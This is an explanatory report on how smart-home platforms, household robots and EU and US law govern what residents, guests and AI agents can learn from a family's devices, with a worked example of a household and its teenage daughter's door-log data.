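Whichever rule applies, the consent screen gives Ana and Mia no extra protection from a decision Ben has already made. Consent screens exist so that users can decide whether to trust somebody else's app, but here Ben both prepares the screen and approves it.

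### What ordinary apps can get from Google Home

The older rules are much clearer about devices. If the robot's maker offers an ordinary app that links to Google Home, Ben sees a consent screen with several levels of choice, which Google's *Manage third-party app control of smart home devices* sets out:

- He can tap "Allow", which gives the app every device of the types it has registered for. It also links devices of those types that join the home later.
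- He can open the settings and switch off whole types of device. The app then links future devices only in the types he left on.
- For types that Google considers sensitive, such as locks, he can choose individual devices. If he leaves out even one lock, the app won't link new locks automatically. To restore automatic linking, he has to share all of them.

Suppose Ben lets the robot's app read the home's motion sensors in January, when the only sensors are in the hall and the bedroom. In March the family puts one in Mia's room. If Ben tapped "Allow" in January, the app can read the new sensor without anyone approving it, and Mia may never have seen the consent screen.

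Google gives users more control over sharing locks, presumably because an app could unlock the door. Giving locks priority is questionable for privacy, because a motion sensor can show when Ana goes to bed and how often she gets up at night. Unless Google also counts motion sensors as sensitive, Ben can't share the one in the bedroom without sharing the one in the bathroom.

Once Ben approves a device, Google lets the app both read its state and operate it. The consent screen lets him choose which homes, device types and individual devices to share, but it doesn't let him share a sensor's current state while withholding its history.

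An app can use automations to learn a little that these limits would otherwise block. It can create one that starts when somebody says a chosen phrase to a Google speaker. The app needs permission to access the device that then acts, but not the speaker that hears the phrase. Suppose the robot's app can read the hall lamp and sets it to come on whenever someone says "good night". The app could then learn that somebody has said it by checking the lamp, though it couldn't listen to the speaker.

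### When only one resident unlinks

Ana and Ben might each connect the robot's app to the same home. If Ben later changes his mind, he can delete his connection in his Google Account. That removes the access he granted, but Ana's connection still works, so the robot can keep reading the sensors through it. Ben's account page doesn't show permissions that other managers of the home have granted.

To disconnect the robot from the whole household, Ben has to open the Google Home app, find the robot's app in the list of linked apps and unlink the home. On the same page, a manager can remove one person's access or a single device's, such as a phone the family no longer has. Ana could therefore end Ben's connection without using his phone. Google warns that automations created by a removed app will no longer run as expected, which may discourage a family from removing an app it relies on every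 morning.

Unlinking stops only future reads. If the robot has saved a month of bedroom readings in its own memory, it keeps them, and the family would need to delete them through the robot's maker.

### Admins, Members and the activity history

Google treats history more carefully when it decides what people may see. According to 9to5Google's *Google details Home app 'Member' role with limited access, support for children*, a home's residents can be Admins or Members. By default, a Member can use devices and watch a live camera feed but can't add devices or change how they work. An additional "Settings" permission gives wider control, and an "Activity" permission gives access to the history of cameras, locks, Nest Wifi and people's presence at home.

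This is close to the distinction missing from the app consent screen. If Ana makes Joan a Member without Activity, Joan can see a camera's live picture during her visit but can't look up what the family did on Tuesday. Activity is still a broad permission, because a person who needs the lock's history to check on a delivery also gets the camera and presence history.

Mia could also be a Member, and without the Activity permission she couldn't see the log about her that Ben can read. In the same update, Google added support for children under 13 if they belong to the family's Google group, and suggested that a child could use the app to unlock the door after school. These details come from version 3.33 of the app. By June 2026 the app had reached version 4.18, so some permissions may have changed.

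If Joan connects an agent to Home MCP, the agent should not be able to read history that Joan can't read. Google applies a rule of this kind to some automations in the Home APIs, where both the app and the user must have access to the device that acts. That rule doesn't establish that Home MCP restricts agents in the same way. Ben's agent can't be used to test this, because Ben is an Admin and can already see the history.

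### Q1 and Q2 in Google Home

For Q1, Ben could link an ordinary app from the robot's maker and approve the device type that includes the bedroom sensor. He can refuse by switching that type off, but this also hides the other sensors of that type from the robot. With Home MCP, the robot could presumably read the sensor as soon as Ben connects the robot, so the only sure way to refuse is not to connect it.

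Q2 depends on whether the robot can read history. The ordinary route gives it the state of the devices Ben approves, so it would have to save its own log from then on. Home MCP gives it the event history. A week is well within what Google keeps. A Google information sheet for installers lists 30 or 60 days of event recordings and ten days of continuous video. By default, Home Assistant keeps detailed history for less time.

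| Query | Home Assistant | Ordinary app in Google Home | Google Home MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1, allow | Expose the sensor and offer Device control | Approve the sensor's type | Connect the robot |
| Q1, refuse | Hide the sensor and use an ordinary account | Switch the type off | Leave the robot unconnected; a narrower refusal may not exist |
| Q2, allow | Offer the "Home Assistant" set to an administrator's account | No switch for history | Connect the robot |
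| Q2, refuse | Use an ordinary account and hide the door | Switch off locks, door sensors and cameras | Leave the robot unconnected; a narrower refusal may not exist |

Ben may not need the robot, because Google's own assistant, Gemini for Home, already answers questions of this kind. In May, release notes from Google (2026) suggested asking it, "When did the nanny come home?" If a resident has told the assistant that the nanny's name is Alice, it can search the camera history for a face labeled Alice. It could presumably find Mia or Joan in the same way.

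The notes for later that month describe new automations that start when a camera detects something, such as a named person getting out of a car. Ben could use one to have a speaker announce Mia whenever she walks up to the door. He would then learn each arrival time without asking for a log. At that point, Google didn't yet offer early access to Gemini for Home in homes with a child's account on Family Link, its parental supervision service. If Mia had such an account, the whole family would have had to wait for the new assistant.

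The robot could also use its loudspeaker to ask Google's assistant the question aloud through a Google speaker, without using any of these permissions. Whether it got an answer would depend on how the speaker treats a voice it doesn't recognise, and the consent screen for linked apps wouldn't apply.

### Q3 needs the robot's maker to open a door

In Q3 the house requests information from the robot, so the robot has to offer the tools. Home Assistant can already use tools offered this way. Its *Model Context Protocol Client* describes how the conversation agent, the software that interprets spoken or typed requests, can use another service's MCP server. One suggested use is a server that lets the agent remember things between conversations, which is fairly similar to the robot's memory of what Ben said.

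The robot's maker would have to let Home Assistant reach its MCP server over the network, so a program that runs only inside the robot would need a proxy. If the server requires a sign-in, the maker would also have to supply a client ID and secret. The server must also offer tools, because Home Assistant's client doesn't support MCP "resources", which are data for an application to read. If the maker published the robot's floor map as a resource and provided no tools, the connection would fail at set-up.

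If a maker offers no such server, Home Assistant can't make up for it. 1X advertises that NEO can recall earlier conversations, but that doesn't imply that another company's system can query them. A buyer who cares about Q3 would want separate answers about the map, the camera images and the conversations, because a maker could reasonably give access to the map but not to the other two.

Even if the robot has a suitable server, the house won't use it until somebody opens the conversation agent's settings and selects that server by name. This is a better default than offering everything at once, but the choice applies to the whole server. Home Assistant checks for new tools every 30 minutes, so if the maker first offers only a battery reading and later adds a tool for searching conversations, the house may be able to use the new tool without anyone approving it separately.

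The selection is also set for the conversation agent, not for each resident. Once Ana has connected the robot's memory, Joan might ask the wall speaker what Ben said last night, and the robot would receive a request from the house that doesn't identify her. The robot could refuse all such requests or require a token that identifies the person asking, but its maker would have to design that.

The family may not need Q3 for its original purpose. If Ana exposes the thermostat through Device control, the robot can turn the heating down when Ben goes away, without the house needing access to the conversation. This would require switching off read-only, which would also let the robot operate everything else on the exposed list.

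## Who in the household may decide what is shared?

On Home Assistant and Google Home, the people who run the home's account decide most of what is shared, so Ben can approve his own request for Mia's arrival times. Families tend to tell researchers they want more separation. In *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety*, Wen, Liu and Yao (2025) worked with 13 pairs of a parent and a child aged 13 to 15. The families wanted several AI agents with privacy boundaries between them, even if a single system ran them all. Those boundaries help with Q3, where Ben has told the robot something, but much less with Q2, because Mia never told anyone what the door log records. A household could settle Q2 by at least five different rules, and Ben would get the whole week, part of it or nothing depending on the rule.

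### Separate agents for separate confidences

Wen and colleagues interviewed each parent and child alone for 20 minutes about tools such as ChatGPT. A week later, each pair returned for a two-hour session. They imagined agents for their own home and listed the data each agent would need. They separately rated how comfortable they were with sharing that data, then wrote rules together.

Their ideas fell into three roles. A household manager would handle email, chores and schedules, and watch for scams. A tutor would help with homework and teach safety skills such as spotting fake news. A family therapist would listen to worries that a teenager might not want to take to a parent, such as bullying or unwanted sexual pictures. One father said that if the therapist knows something, it "doesn't mean necessarily that others have the same privilege of knowing it". Ana and Ben's robot is harder to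 divide into roles, because the same machine tidies the rooms and hears Mia complain about school. Access would have to be restricted between parts of the robot's memory as well as between the robot and the house.

From these sessions the researchers drew four principles:

- Memory segregation: each agent keeps its own memory, so what Mia tells the therapist stays out of the household manager's records. (A later section covers how a maker could build this.)
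- Conversational consent: an agent asks, in ordinary conversation, before it passes anything on. In Q3, the robot would ask Ben whether it may tell the house about his weekend away.
- Selective sharing: once Ben agrees, only the relevant part goes. The house gets the dates and not the reason for the trip.
- Progressive memory: the system discards information over time and keeps only what bears on safety.

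All four suit Q3 fairly well. The last could make Q2 worse, because if "safety" includes what time a 15-year-old gets home, the system would keep the door log.

The proposal also makes a large exception, which the researchers call a duty to disclose. The parents set the criteria for disclosure, and Mia knows what they are. If she told the therapist agent that she was harming herself, it would explain that her parents need to know and help her prepare to tell them. If she hadn't told them after an agreed period, the agent would do so itself and let her know. If she were in immediate danger, it would tell them directly.

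This was a small study of hypothetical systems, and nobody has used the design that came out of it. The families were mostly middle class or better off and lived in the United States. Each parent and child wrote their rules in the same room, which may have made some teenagers more agreeable than they would be at home. Not all the teenagers wanted an AI confidant. One 13-year-old liked the idea that an AI wouldn't judge him, but called a talking buddy stupid when his mother suggested it.

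### What households wanted from a shared robot

A robot makes these boundaries harder to keep because it moves around and can record whoever it meets. In *It's like a pet… but my pet doesn't collect data about me*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invited 15 households (36 people aged 3 to 67) to a laboratory that resembled a living room. Each household met a Temi, a mobile robot with a touchscreen. A researcher in the room controlled it remotely and told the participants so. The participants marked on a plan of their own home where such a robot could go. Then they heard short stories about privacy problems and suggested designs to prevent those problems.

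Most participants wanted a separate profile for each person, closed to everyone else. They also suggested a log of who had looked at the robot's data, an alert when another user opened its camera, and private messages sent to one person's phone instead of played through the loudspeaker. Almost all the households wanted a physical control as well, such as a lens cover or an off button, because they didn't trust a spoken command to stop the recording.

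Li and colleagues recommend letting people read only the stored data relevant to them, such as a video they appear in or something they asked the robot to save. If the house followed that rule, Mia could read her own arrival times and Ben couldn't. But six of the eight households with children under 18 discussed parental controls. Parents of older children wanted to be able to review their child's conversations with the robot. The sessions therefore support both Mia's side of Q2 and Ben's.

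One mother suggested sending the robot to her children's rooms to check on them. Her 11-year-old daughter replied that she would tell it to turn off. The mother then wondered which of them should be able to switch it on and off, and imagined the two of them "going back and forth".

Profiles also have drawbacks. To keep Mia's conversations from Ben, the robot has to recognise them both, probably by face or voice, and notice when Ben is standing next to her. Some participants accepted this in return for control over their own data. Others didn't want to manage a robot at all, and one said she would rather let the company have the data. Each household had only one session with the robot, so these are first reactions, and most participants were white, well-educated Americans.

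### Permission depends on the person and the task

*Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)* (He, Golla and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of a larger group about ordinary smart-home devices. Each of the 425 American participants considered one of 22 capabilities, such as watching a camera's live video or deleting a lock's log, and said whether each of six people should be able to use it always, sometimes or never. The six were a spouse, a 16-year-old, an 8-year-old, a visiting relative, a babysitter and a neighbour.

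On average across the capabilities, 93.5% of participants would always allow a spouse access, compared with 18.1% for a visiting relative, 10.3% for a babysitter, 8.3% for the 8-year-old and 0.7% for the neighbour. Participants gave the 16-year-old more access than the 8-year-old for 12 of the 17 capabilities that applied to both.

The task mattered as well as the relationship. People usually trusted a relative a little more than a babysitter, but 57.1% would never let the relative watch live video, compared with 33.3% for the babysitter, who might need the camera to look after a child. Only about 19 people judged each capability, so individual percentages like these are rough.

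Weijia He and colleagues turned the clearest patterns into suggested defaults. A spouse can use everything except log deletion, which nobody should be able to use. Visitors can't use locks, doors or cameras. Under these defaults, Ana and Ben could read the door log in the invented household but Joan couldn't, which is probably what most families would expect.

But survey participants decided who could use the log as one of the lock's features, without being asked to consider whose movements it would show. Someone who trusts a spouse with the lock's history may not have considered that a daughter might object. The rule against deletion also prevents Mia from removing a record of herself.

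### Most households stop using the settings

Households may not use even good settings. For *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, Zeng and Roesner (2019) gave seven households near Seattle an app for controlling their devices and followed them for about a month. The app could limit a device to certain people or to people nearby, let a child use it only when an adult was there, and send permission requests to someone with more authority.

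Most of the households tried these controls in the first few days and then went back to the least restrictive settings. The only exception was a flat of three roommates. Each blocked the others from controlling her bedroom light, though none of them ever tried to control another's.

Trust was the most common explanation. Couples, roommates and even some parents said that the others wouldn't misuse the devices. Convenience mattered too, since people often wanted to turn off a light they had left on. Some controls were also too much trouble. One mother wanted her nanny to control the lights only while the nanny was in the house, but never got round to adding her to the app. She did give her husband a child's privileges after he accidentally paired some devices several times.

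In another home, a woman let her mother-in-law use the devices through an Amazon Echo speaker, which bypassed the app's restrictions. A valet robot that answers anyone who speaks to it could let people bypass restrictions in the same way.

The trial suggests that Ana and Ben will probably keep whatever arrangement the maker chose, so the choice of default matters more than the number of options. It doesn't show that Mia would be happy to rely on trust. The households had volunteered and got on well. Many of their devices were lights and simple sensors, and it is easier to trust a roommate not to switch off a lamp than to trust a father not to look at a log.

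### Five rules for Q2

Suppose the three of them disagree. Ben wants Mia's arrival times for all seven days. Ana would share Monday to Thursday, because those are school nights, and Mia would share none. The household could settle this in several ways.

| Rule | What Ben gets | Ana's say | Mia's say |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner decides | Seven days if he is the owner, four if Ana is | Full or none | None |
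| Priority by role | No result, because he and Ana tie | Equal to Ben's | None |
| Negotiation | Monday to Thursday | Equal to Ben's | None, at a child's rank |
| Unanimous consent | Nothing | A veto | A veto |
| Access first, notice afterwards | Seven days | Can object if she hears of it | Can object afterwards |

Letting the owner decide is simple and closest to what the platforms do now, but a family may not have a single owner. Ana might have bought the lock and Ben might have set up the account. If both are administrators, either can connect the robot even if the other objects.

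#### Rank and negotiation

Sikder, Babun and colleagues (2020), in *KRATOS*, built a system for Samsung's SmartThings platform that combines rank with negotiation. Each user has a number, and a lower number means more authority. In their implementation, both parents have 0, other adults 1, guests 2 and children 3. Take two people who want different temperature ranges, in degrees Fahrenheit:

- One wants 60–70, the other wants 75–80, and the first has the higher rank. Kratos sets 60–70.
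- They have equal rank and want 60–70 and 65–75. Kratos sets the overlap, 65–70.
- They have equal rank and want 60–70 and 75–80. There is no overlap, so Kratos proposes roughly the average, 67–75. If they refuse, it asks someone of higher rank to decide.

We can apply this to Q2 by treating the days as the range. Ben's seven days and Ana's four overlap from Monday to Thursday, so Ben gets those four days. Mia's refusal has no effect because she ranks below both of them. If the family registers Joan as a guest, Mia also ranks below Joan. That ranking is strange for a record of Mia's own movements, though it may be reasonable for a thermostat.

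Raising Mia to her parents' rank doesn't solve the problem. Her range would be empty, so there would be no overlap, and the system would look for a midpoint of perhaps two days. But Mia objects to her father reading the log at all, so limiting him to two days wouldn't partly satisfy her. If she refused the compromise, there would be nobody of higher rank to appeal to. Ranking people separately for each record, with Mia first for records about herself, might work better, but Kratos gives each person a single rank.

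Sikder and colleagues designed Kratos to control devices, where mistakes are easier to undo than when sharing records. Ana can turn the heating down again an hour later, but she can't make Ben forget what he has read. Sikder and colleagues report that Kratos resolved every conflict in their tests, meaning the software applied its rules correctly. That result doesn't show whether the people who lost those conflicts thought the outcomes were fair.

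There seems to be some demand for automatic negotiation. In a later survey of 72 people, which Sikder, Babun and colleagues report in *Who's Controlling My Device?*, 75% wanted it, and 89% had found that someone else in the home had changed their settings. The participants were 16 to 44 years old, and some were recruited through a university-wide call, so the survey is weak evidence about families like Mia's.

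#### Everyone agrees, or everyone finds out

Unanimous consent protects Mia best, since her refusal alone blocks sharing. It needs an exception for emergencies, because Mia can't consent if she is missing, and the family has to decide who may declare an emergency. The front-door log also covers Ana and Joan, so they must consent too unless Mia's entries can be separated from theirs.

The opposite approach is to allow access and tell people about it. *Optimistic Access Control for the Smart Home*, by Malkin, Luo and colleagues, takes this idea from earlier research on computer security. In one example, a doctor in an emergency opens the file of another doctor's patient and has to justify it later. In the household version, a resident who has been approved once can read a device's records at any time, but anyone whose data they read gets a notification.

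A series of surveys covered 604 American adults. In one, 100 people compared notification with silent access and with asking permission every time, for ten kinds of device. On average, only 20% chose notification, but it was the most popular choice for cameras, locks and security systems. In another survey of 100 people, about cameras and speakers, 66% thought notification protected privacy well and 60% found it convenient. Nearly three quarters thought asking every time would be inconvenient.

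Under this rule, Ben gets his week of arrival times, and Mia gets a message on her phone saying that he has them. She can complain to him, and he may hesitate to do it again. Ana is notified only if Ben also reads her entries.

The rule depends on Ben caring what Mia thinks. Malkin and colleagues expect that it could work between parents and children, but they surveyed only adults. They also set aside cases where one device requests another's data, as the robot does here. To be useful, the notice has to name Ben as well as the robot, so the request has to identify both. If the robot reads the log on its own initiative, to time Mia's dinner, she gets a notice even though nobody asked it to read the log. She might soon start ignoring the notices. One of Zeng and Roesner's participants complained of getting four notifications every time somebody walked through the front door.

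In a home where people get along, telling Mia when Ben reads the door log still seems a better default than letting him read it without her knowing. It adds almost no work for Ben, and Mia at least learns what he has read. For bedroom video or a remembered conversation, asking first is probably worth the inconvenience, because finding out afterwards doesn't help much.

### When one person's permission exposes another

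All five rules are easier to apply when everyone knows whose record it is, but often they don't. If Ben allows Q3, he also exposes whatever he told the robot about Mia. If Ana lets the robot listen in the kitchen, it may record Joan on the phone. These are examples of second-hand harm, where the person harmed is not the one who gave permission.

*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants designed around one user and counted 118 cases in which the involvement of other people created a risk. People who never use the assistant can enter its records through the user's own information, such as messages that mention a friend, or through sensors that pick up whoever is nearby. A valet robot with access to Ben's messages would collect information about other people in both ways.

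Chen and colleagues describe shared voice assistants that could reveal something sensitive one user had said when another user later asked about the same conversation. In some systems with shared memory, deleting or restricting a piece of information didn't work consistently for every user. Ben might ask the robot to forget what he said about Mia, but it might still answer Ana's questions about his remarks.

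Only six of the 118 cases concerned households and families, and workplaces were the most common setting. About a fifth of the cases came from the researchers' reasoning rather than evidence the study collected. The review therefore gives good reason to expect this kind of harm, but it can't show how often it happens in homes.

Requiring consent from everyone a record mentions would stop most sharing of conversations, because people often talk about each other. A more practical rule for Q3 would let Ben release facts about himself, such as the dates of his trip, while the robot holds back anything about Mia or Joan. This is close to Wen and colleagues' selective sharing. The robot would have to separate Ben's facts from other people's correctly, and some facts concern more than one person. For example, sharing "I'm picking Mia up from the clinic on Friday" with the house would reveal both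 when Ben will be out and something about Mia's health.

### Guests, carers and landlords

Most research on guests concerns what they should be able to control. Everyone in the 72-person survey wanted guests' access restricted. There is less research on what the home may learn about a guest, but the households that met the Temi robot did discuss it. Some wanted a guest mode in which the robot stays inactive until a resident allows it to respond. Some would unplug it or ask for the guest's consent. One older couple planned to tell visitors about the robot first, explain what it could do, and let them decide.

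Joan is in a weaker position than a friend who comes for dinner. Pattnaik, Li and Nurse (2024), in *Security and Privacy Perspectives of People Living in Shared Home Environments*, summarise earlier research on nannies, which found that cameras can affect whether a nanny takes a job and that the employer's power limits how much she can negotiate. If Ana asks Joan whether the robot may record her, Joan may say yes because she needs the work. Her permission is then poor evidence that she doesn't mind. (What the law counts as consent is a separate question.)

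One fairer arrangement would be for Ana to decide what the family needs to know about Joan's visits, tell Joan what that is, and block the robot's access to the rest. The family might need to know that Joan came on Tuesday, but not what she said on the phone or how long she spent in each room.

Pattnaik and colleagues used a survey and posts on the discussion site Reddit to study homes where the residents aren't related. In such homes, the person with the most control over a device may live elsewhere. Most of the residents whose landlords owned shared smart devices had never received any details about what data the devices collected. In one post, a resident asked how to limit the access of a former housemate who had left on bad terms but still had a legal right to enter. A rule that lets the owner decide would favour the landlord, and a rule that requires unanimous consent might still include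 the former housemate if nobody had updated the list of people who must agree. About 85% of the survey's participants trusted the people they lived with, yet half thought devices in a shared home were less secure than those in a family home.

### Should Ben be able to read Mia's records?

Ana and Ben are responsible for a 15-year-old, and teenagers don't always tell their parents when something is wrong. A week of arrival times could show a change that one late evening wouldn't. Reading the log is also less intrusive than tracking Mia's phone, because the log records when she came home but not where she had been. Parents in both recent studies wanted some oversight of this kind. One family that Wen and colleagues interviewed liked the idea of an alert if the child bought beer through the mother's shopping account.

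However, Q2 is about last week, and knowing when Mia came home last Tuesday can't help her get home safely tonight. Parents who want to check that a child is back from school only need to know whether the child is home now. Ben could ask Mia, or get an alert if she isn't home by an agreed time, without seeing a table of her movements.

Monitoring can also backfire. Wen and colleagues review earlier research that links excessive monitoring to strained relationships and to children who evade it. Mia could come in behind someone else, or stay at a friend's house and say less about it, and her parents would then have a misleading log. The teenagers in the study wanted to raise safety problems with their parents on their own terms. The parents also valued direct conversation. One father said he and his daughter should communicate about such problems themselves, "not through the AI".

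Much of the disagreement is about whether Ben needs the record to protect Mia or wants it to check up on her, and whether she knows he can read it. He has a much stronger case for seeing tonight's record than last week's. As a reasonable compromise, the house could alert both parents when Mia is late, and release past arrival times only if the parents have a specific worry and tell her first. The idea of telling her first comes from the duty to disclose, under which the teenager hears before the parents do. Mia should probably also have a say in what counts as late, which the original proposal leaves to the parents.

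The rule would also need to change as Mia gets older. In the survey by He and colleagues, the user's age affected the decisions of 78% of participants on average, more than any other factor, though some explained that they meant maturity. Participants in the robot sessions expected parental controls to loosen over time. The family could set a date, such as Mia's next birthday, when Ben's access ends unless all three agree to renew it. None of these studies tested such an arrangement.

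### When a partner is abusive

Now suppose that Ben is controlling and watches Ana. He can use Q1 to find out whether she is in the bedroom, and Q2, with her name in place of Mia's, to find out when she came home. Pattnaik and colleagues summarise research on abusers who use smart devices to control a partner's heating, hot water and lighting, and who monitor the partner through cameras and audio recordings. Victims in that research worried about shared accounts, activity logs and remote access.

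The five rules offer Ana little protection. If the owner decides, Ben can make himself the owner. If rank decides, he can assign the ranks, as in the much more harmless case of the husband with a child's privileges. If everyone must consent, he can pressure her to agree. Malkin and colleagues accept that notification fails when the reader doesn't mind being discovered, and an abuser may even want his partner to know that he is watching. Notification could also work against Ana, because the system could notify Ben when she checks the log to see what it holds about them both.

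Zeng and Roesner excluded abusive homes from their study and say that their app wouldn't provide adequate protection in one. They point out that the same administrator powers let a parent restrict a child and an abuser restrict a partner, a conflict that better settings can't easily remove. Keeping less history would help somewhat, since Ben can't read what the house has already deleted, but the person who controls the account usually also controls how much is kept.

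## What does the law say about access to household data?

In the European Union, Ben can usually make a smart-lock company send the lock's data to the company behind his robot, but this right is much weaker when the data is about Mia. In the United States, a federal appeals court has made it harder for a company to use anti-hacking law against an AI agent sent by its customer, but the company doesn't have to cooperate with the agent. Mia's protection comes mainly from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which binds the companies but mostly doesn't apply to her father. In this section, the family lives in the EU except where the American case comes up.

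### Making a company release its data

The European Union's *Data Act* (2023) has applied since 12 September 2025. It gives rights to the "user" of a connected product, meaning the person who owns or rents it or receives its related digital service. On request, the company holding the data must give the user free access to it in a machine-readable format. Where relevant and technically feasible, access must be continuous and in real time, so the right can cover live sensor readings as well as stored logs.

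Ben can also have the lock company send the data straight to the robot's maker. He or a party acting on his behalf can make the request, though the Act doesn't specify whether a request the robot sends on its own initiative would count. The lock company can charge the robot's maker a reasonable fee but can't charge Ben. The maker may use the data only for the purposes it agreed with him, and must erase personal data once it's no longer needed for those purposes.

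If several companies supplied the family's devices, Ben has to ask each of them separately. A family that runs Home Assistant on its own computer already has its records, so the right to request records matters most when they are stored in a manufacturer's cloud.

The Act covers raw readings and data that a company has processed only enough to make them usable. It excludes conclusions that a company has invested in drawing, especially with its own complex algorithms. It also excludes "content", such as audiovisual material, and readings that the product never sends or stores outside the part that generated them.

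| Record | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Front-door openings, with times | Yes | Raw events from a connected product |
| Whether the bedroom sensor detects motion | Yes, if the sensor transmits it | Raw reading |
| "Mia gets home later on Thursdays" | Probably not | A conclusion from the readings |
| The robot's floor map | Unclear | The robot may compute it from several sensors with its maker's own algorithms |
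| Camera clips | Unclear | The Act counts recordings as data but excludes content |
| Ben telling the robot to turn down the heating | Yes | He is using one product through a virtual assistant |

Leaving out conclusions does little for Mia's privacy, because the robot can draw its own from the raw times.

### When the company can say no

A company can't refuse a request just because some of the data is a trade secret. It has to identify that data and agree with Ben, or with the robot company, on ways to keep it confidential. If they can't agree, or if the recipient breaks the agreement, the company can withhold the secret part. To refuse outright, it must show that disclosure is highly likely to cause it serious economic damage despite those precautions. It has to give its reasons in writing and notify a national authority, and Ben can complain to the authority or go to court. It would be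 hard to claim that the time a door opened is a trade secret, though the claim would be more plausible for the output of a new robot's depth cameras.

Under the security exception, Ben and the company may restrict access by contract only if that access could undermine security requirements that the law sets for the product and seriously harm people's health, safety or security. A lock company might argue that a log showing when the house is empty would help a burglar, but it is open to dispute whether that alone undermines the lock's security requirements.

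Two other limits could matter more in practice:

- Small makers are exempt from these duties unless they belong to a larger group or work as its subcontractor. A start-up that sells a few hundred robots may owe Ben nothing under the Act.
- Companies that the EU has designated as "gatekeepers", its term for the largest platform businesses, can't receive data through this right. The first list, in 2023, included Alphabet, Amazon and Apple. Ben therefore can't use the Act to send the lock's data to Google, although Google and the lock's maker remain free to make their own arrangement.

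Makers of products placed on the EU market after 12 September 2026 must also design them so that the user can get the data easily and securely by default, and directly from the product where relevant and feasible. If Ben's lock dates from 2024, he can still request its data, but this rule didn't require the maker to build in an export function. The rule doesn't require any particular protocol, such as MCP. It also doesn't require the product to keep a history, so a lock that stores no log can comply.

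Before the sale, sellers must also tell buyers what data a product can generate, whether it stores the data on the device or on a server, for how long, and how to retrieve it. That would answer several questions a robot buyer might have about Q3. The Act's preamble says that makers of products that several people typically use should allow separate accounts where relevant. A preamble guides how courts read a law but doesn't create duties by itself.

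### Amendments under negotiation

The European Commission proposed changes to the Data Act and the GDPR in 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to the law firm Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the proposal doesn't appear to reopen the core rules on access to data from connected products. The Council of the EU announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026).

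The treatment of trade secrets has been disputed. Earlier in the year, a note from the Council of the EU listed the rule on outright refusals as an open issue. In June, Czechia objected in comments to the Council that the draft would make the exemptions "widely applicable". Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, describes the October position as protecting trade secrets and weakening data protection, but White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that it keeps the GDPR's current definition of personal data.

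Two committees of the European Parliament produced their own draft of the Digital Omnibus in June. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) says the draft would add to the oversight provisions in the Data Act. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on one text, and as of 17 November, the *Digitaler Omnibus* page of the news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as planned. For now, the 2023 Data Act applies as it stands, but a robot maker may later find it easier to refuse access to household data.

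### Can a company turn away an agent that its customer sent?

The closest case so far is *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent that can shop on Amazon inside a customer's account. Amazon told Perplexity before and after the launch that its agents weren't allowed. Amazon also objected that the agent didn't identify itself as an AI agent. If it had, Amazon could have blocked it.

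Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law that forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems. Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity had accessed customers' Amazon accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. Jones Day's *Authorized by the user, blocked by the platform* (2026) reports that the judge relied on an earlier case in which a company kept sending messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. The order also required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained, but the appeals court suspended the order during the appeal.

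On 4 August the appeals court cancelled the order. Its reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. The federal law punishes "whoever" gains access, meaning a person or a company. The agent is neither, so the court treated it as a tool.
2. To access a computer is to enter it.
3. Only the browser on the customer's own machine communicated with Amazon. The agent sent screenshots to Perplexity's servers and got instructions back, but those servers never contacted Amazon directly.
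4. The customer therefore accessed Amazon with the help of a tool, and Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity did.

The judges added that courts should read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. They also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary customers criminals for using the agent.

Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider, as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported in August. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). That decision settled only the temporary order. The appeals court had sent the rest of the case back to the lower court without finally deciding Amazon's claims.

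#### How far this reaches a robot

Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), lawyers advising retailers, call the decision "an early and influential guidepost", but the judges wrote that they weren't creating a legal regime for AI agents.

Suppose the family lives in California, and the house system's maker stores the door log in its cloud and tells the robot's maker not to access it. If Ben asks the robot for the log and the robot connects from inside the home with his login, the situation is fairly close to Comet's. But the third step of the reasoning no longer fits if the robot's language model runs on its maker's servers and those servers contact the house's cloud directly. The Ninth Circuit left open whether a company with more control over its agent could be the one gaining access. A robot that reads the log on its own initiative, to time dinner, would also be harder to describe as Ben's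 tool.

If the house system runs entirely on the family's own computer, the robot doesn't access any machine belonging to the system's maker, so any dispute about permission is between the residents.

The court also didn't decide whether a customer's permission is enough when the company objects, because it stopped at the question of access. The ruling doesn't force a company to let an agent in, and the judges noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Those terms would have less force in the EU, where a contract can't take away a user's rights under the Data Act. Even there, Ben has a right to the data but not to any particular way of getting it. The Act also forbids users and third parties to exploit gaps in the protections around the data.

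The case is of little help to Mia. It concerned a company's control over its computers when customers sent an agent into their own accounts, and no other resident was involved who might have objected.

### The household exemption

The GDPR puts most of its duties on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to process personal data. It exempts an individual acting "in the course of a purely personal or household activity", so a resident who reads the home's door log is probably exempt.

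The GDPR's household exemption covers only individuals, not companies. The law's preamble says that it still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for household processing. So the lock company needs a legal basis for storing Mia's arrivals in its cloud, even if it stores them for Ben. The robot's maker needs one too if it processes the same arrivals on its servers. Mia can ask either company for a copy of the data about her, or ask it to erase that data, without having an account, though the company doesn't always have to erase it.

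Whether the exemption covers residents depends largely on the word "purely". In *Ryneš*, a 2014 case about an earlier law with the same exemption, the EU's Court of Justice held that a home camera that also filmed the street wasn't covered. The family's doorbell camera could fall outside the exemption for the same reason, but a motion sensor in the hall wouldn't.

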